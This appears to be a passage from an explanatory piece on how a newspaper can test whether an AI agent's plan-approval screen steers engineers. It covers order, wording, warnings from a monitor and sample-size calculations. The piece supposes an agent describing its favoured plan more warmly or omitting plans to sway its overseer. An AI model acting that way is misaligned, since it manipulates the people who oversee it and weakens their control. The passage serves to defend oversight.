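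Requiring a written reply had no detectable benefit, although forced thinking had helped in the meal experiment. Timing may explain the difference, because the meal designs made people think before they saw the advice, while the written reply came after the chatbot's argument. But the groups of 30 were too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and participants faced no real consequences for choosing a bad hotel.

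The newspaper could apply both findings by asking the engineer to rank cost, speed and ease of undoing before she sees the plans. That takes about a minute. A separate program could also show her a short warning when the agent describes one plan much more warmly than the others. In the Watchdog experiment, roughly a third of the warnings people saw appeared where the script contained no manipulation, so the newspaper should check whether its warnings also make engineers refuse good plans. Poonsiriwong and colleagues add that such a monitor could itself steer people, so someone independent should audit it.

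### Testing the finished screen

The newspaper can test whether position still matters by randomly putting the agent's preferred plan first on some screens and last on others, then comparing how often engineers approve it. It can test a preselected plan or a brighter button in the same way, as long as every plan is acceptable and nothing happens if an engineer doesn't respond. To test the wording, it can show the agent's comments on half the screens and a colleague's neutral rewrite on the other half.

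The number of decisions needed for each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the acceptance rates under the two versions. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when the versions don't differ, counting differences in either direction. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a change from 50% to 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 385 decisions per version.

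| Change in acceptance rate | Decisions per version | Time at 20 decisions a day | Time at 4 decisions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | About 1,560 | 156 working days | 780 years |
| 50% to 60% | About 385 | 38 working days | 192 years |
| 50% to 70% | About 91 | 9 working days | 45 years |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many decisions. A test with 385 decisions per version would miss a change from 50% to 55% about seven times in ten, so finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the screen is fair. Sending engineers fewer requests also slows the test. At five decisions a day instead of 20, it would take 154 days instead of 38.

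The software should pick a version at random for every decision. If it gave each engineer only one version, a difference between two careful engineers and two hasty ones could look like an effect of the layout. The newspaper should also fix the number of decisions in advance, because checking the results daily and stopping at the first significant difference produces many false alarms.

A developer could use the same test to find the screen that gets the most approvals. The newspaper should therefore decide beforehand to treat a large shift as a fault to correct, and should keep the results out of the agent's training.

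Acceptance rates also can't reveal that a plan is missing from every version. To check for this, the newspaper can add practice cases in which independent engineers have already agreed on the best plan, and count how often the agent lists that plan and the overseer picks it.

### Decisions too rare to test

A newspaper that makes four decisions a year as important as the migration will never collect enough for a test. Two hundred companies using the same approval software would make about 800 a year, enough to detect a change from 50% to 60%, but the supplier would have to run the test and publish the result. Or the newspaper could ask 77 engineers to judge ten past migrations each, which gives 770 decisions. But the engineers would have nothing at stake and might read less carefully than someone responsible for a real database.

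Results from small daily requests are weak evidence of how the layout will affect decisions about a migration. The layout may matter less for a migration because engineers look at it more carefully, or more because they know less about it than about routine work.

For the migration itself, the newspaper has to rely on checks that work on a single decision. It can get the second list of plans from outside, and ask two engineers to choose separately, with the plans shown to them in opposite orders. If they disagree, the order may or may not be the cause, but they should compare their reasons before either approves anything. This takes perhaps half a day of a second engineer's time, which is reasonable for a change that would take a day to undo but excessive for one that would take five minutes.
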